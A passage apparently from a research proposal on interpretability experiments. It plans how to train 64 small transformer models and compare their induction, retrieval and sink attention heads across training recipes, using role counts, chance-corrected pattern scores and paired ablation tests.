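The models must be large enough to have retrieval heads. Qiao and colleagues' 217-million-parameter models had them after about 21 billion tokens of training. Training 64 such models would take, roughly estimated, somewhat less computing than one of Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs.

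Some factors can't be changed in isolation. Sharing keys and values removes parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model can match a dense one in total or active parameters, but not both. Qiao and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by resizing other parts of the layer. Training the mixture-of-experts models with both ways of matching parameters would show whether the choice matters, but would add 32 runs.

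Each model should go through three kinds of test. Role tests would count its induction, retrieval and sink heads and record when they appeared. Pattern scores, corrected for chance and for gates, would show whether its heads have counterparts in other refits. Ablation tests would switch off a head and its counterpart to see whether the two models fail on the same prompts.

The combination of results matters more than any single score. If gates lowered the raw pattern score but left the corrected score and the ablation results unchanged, the drop would be an artifact of the raw score. If a new corpus lowered all three kinds of agreement, the corpus would be changing what the heads do. Researchers could also use the same 64 models to compare heads between recipes, with the match between refits as the baseline.
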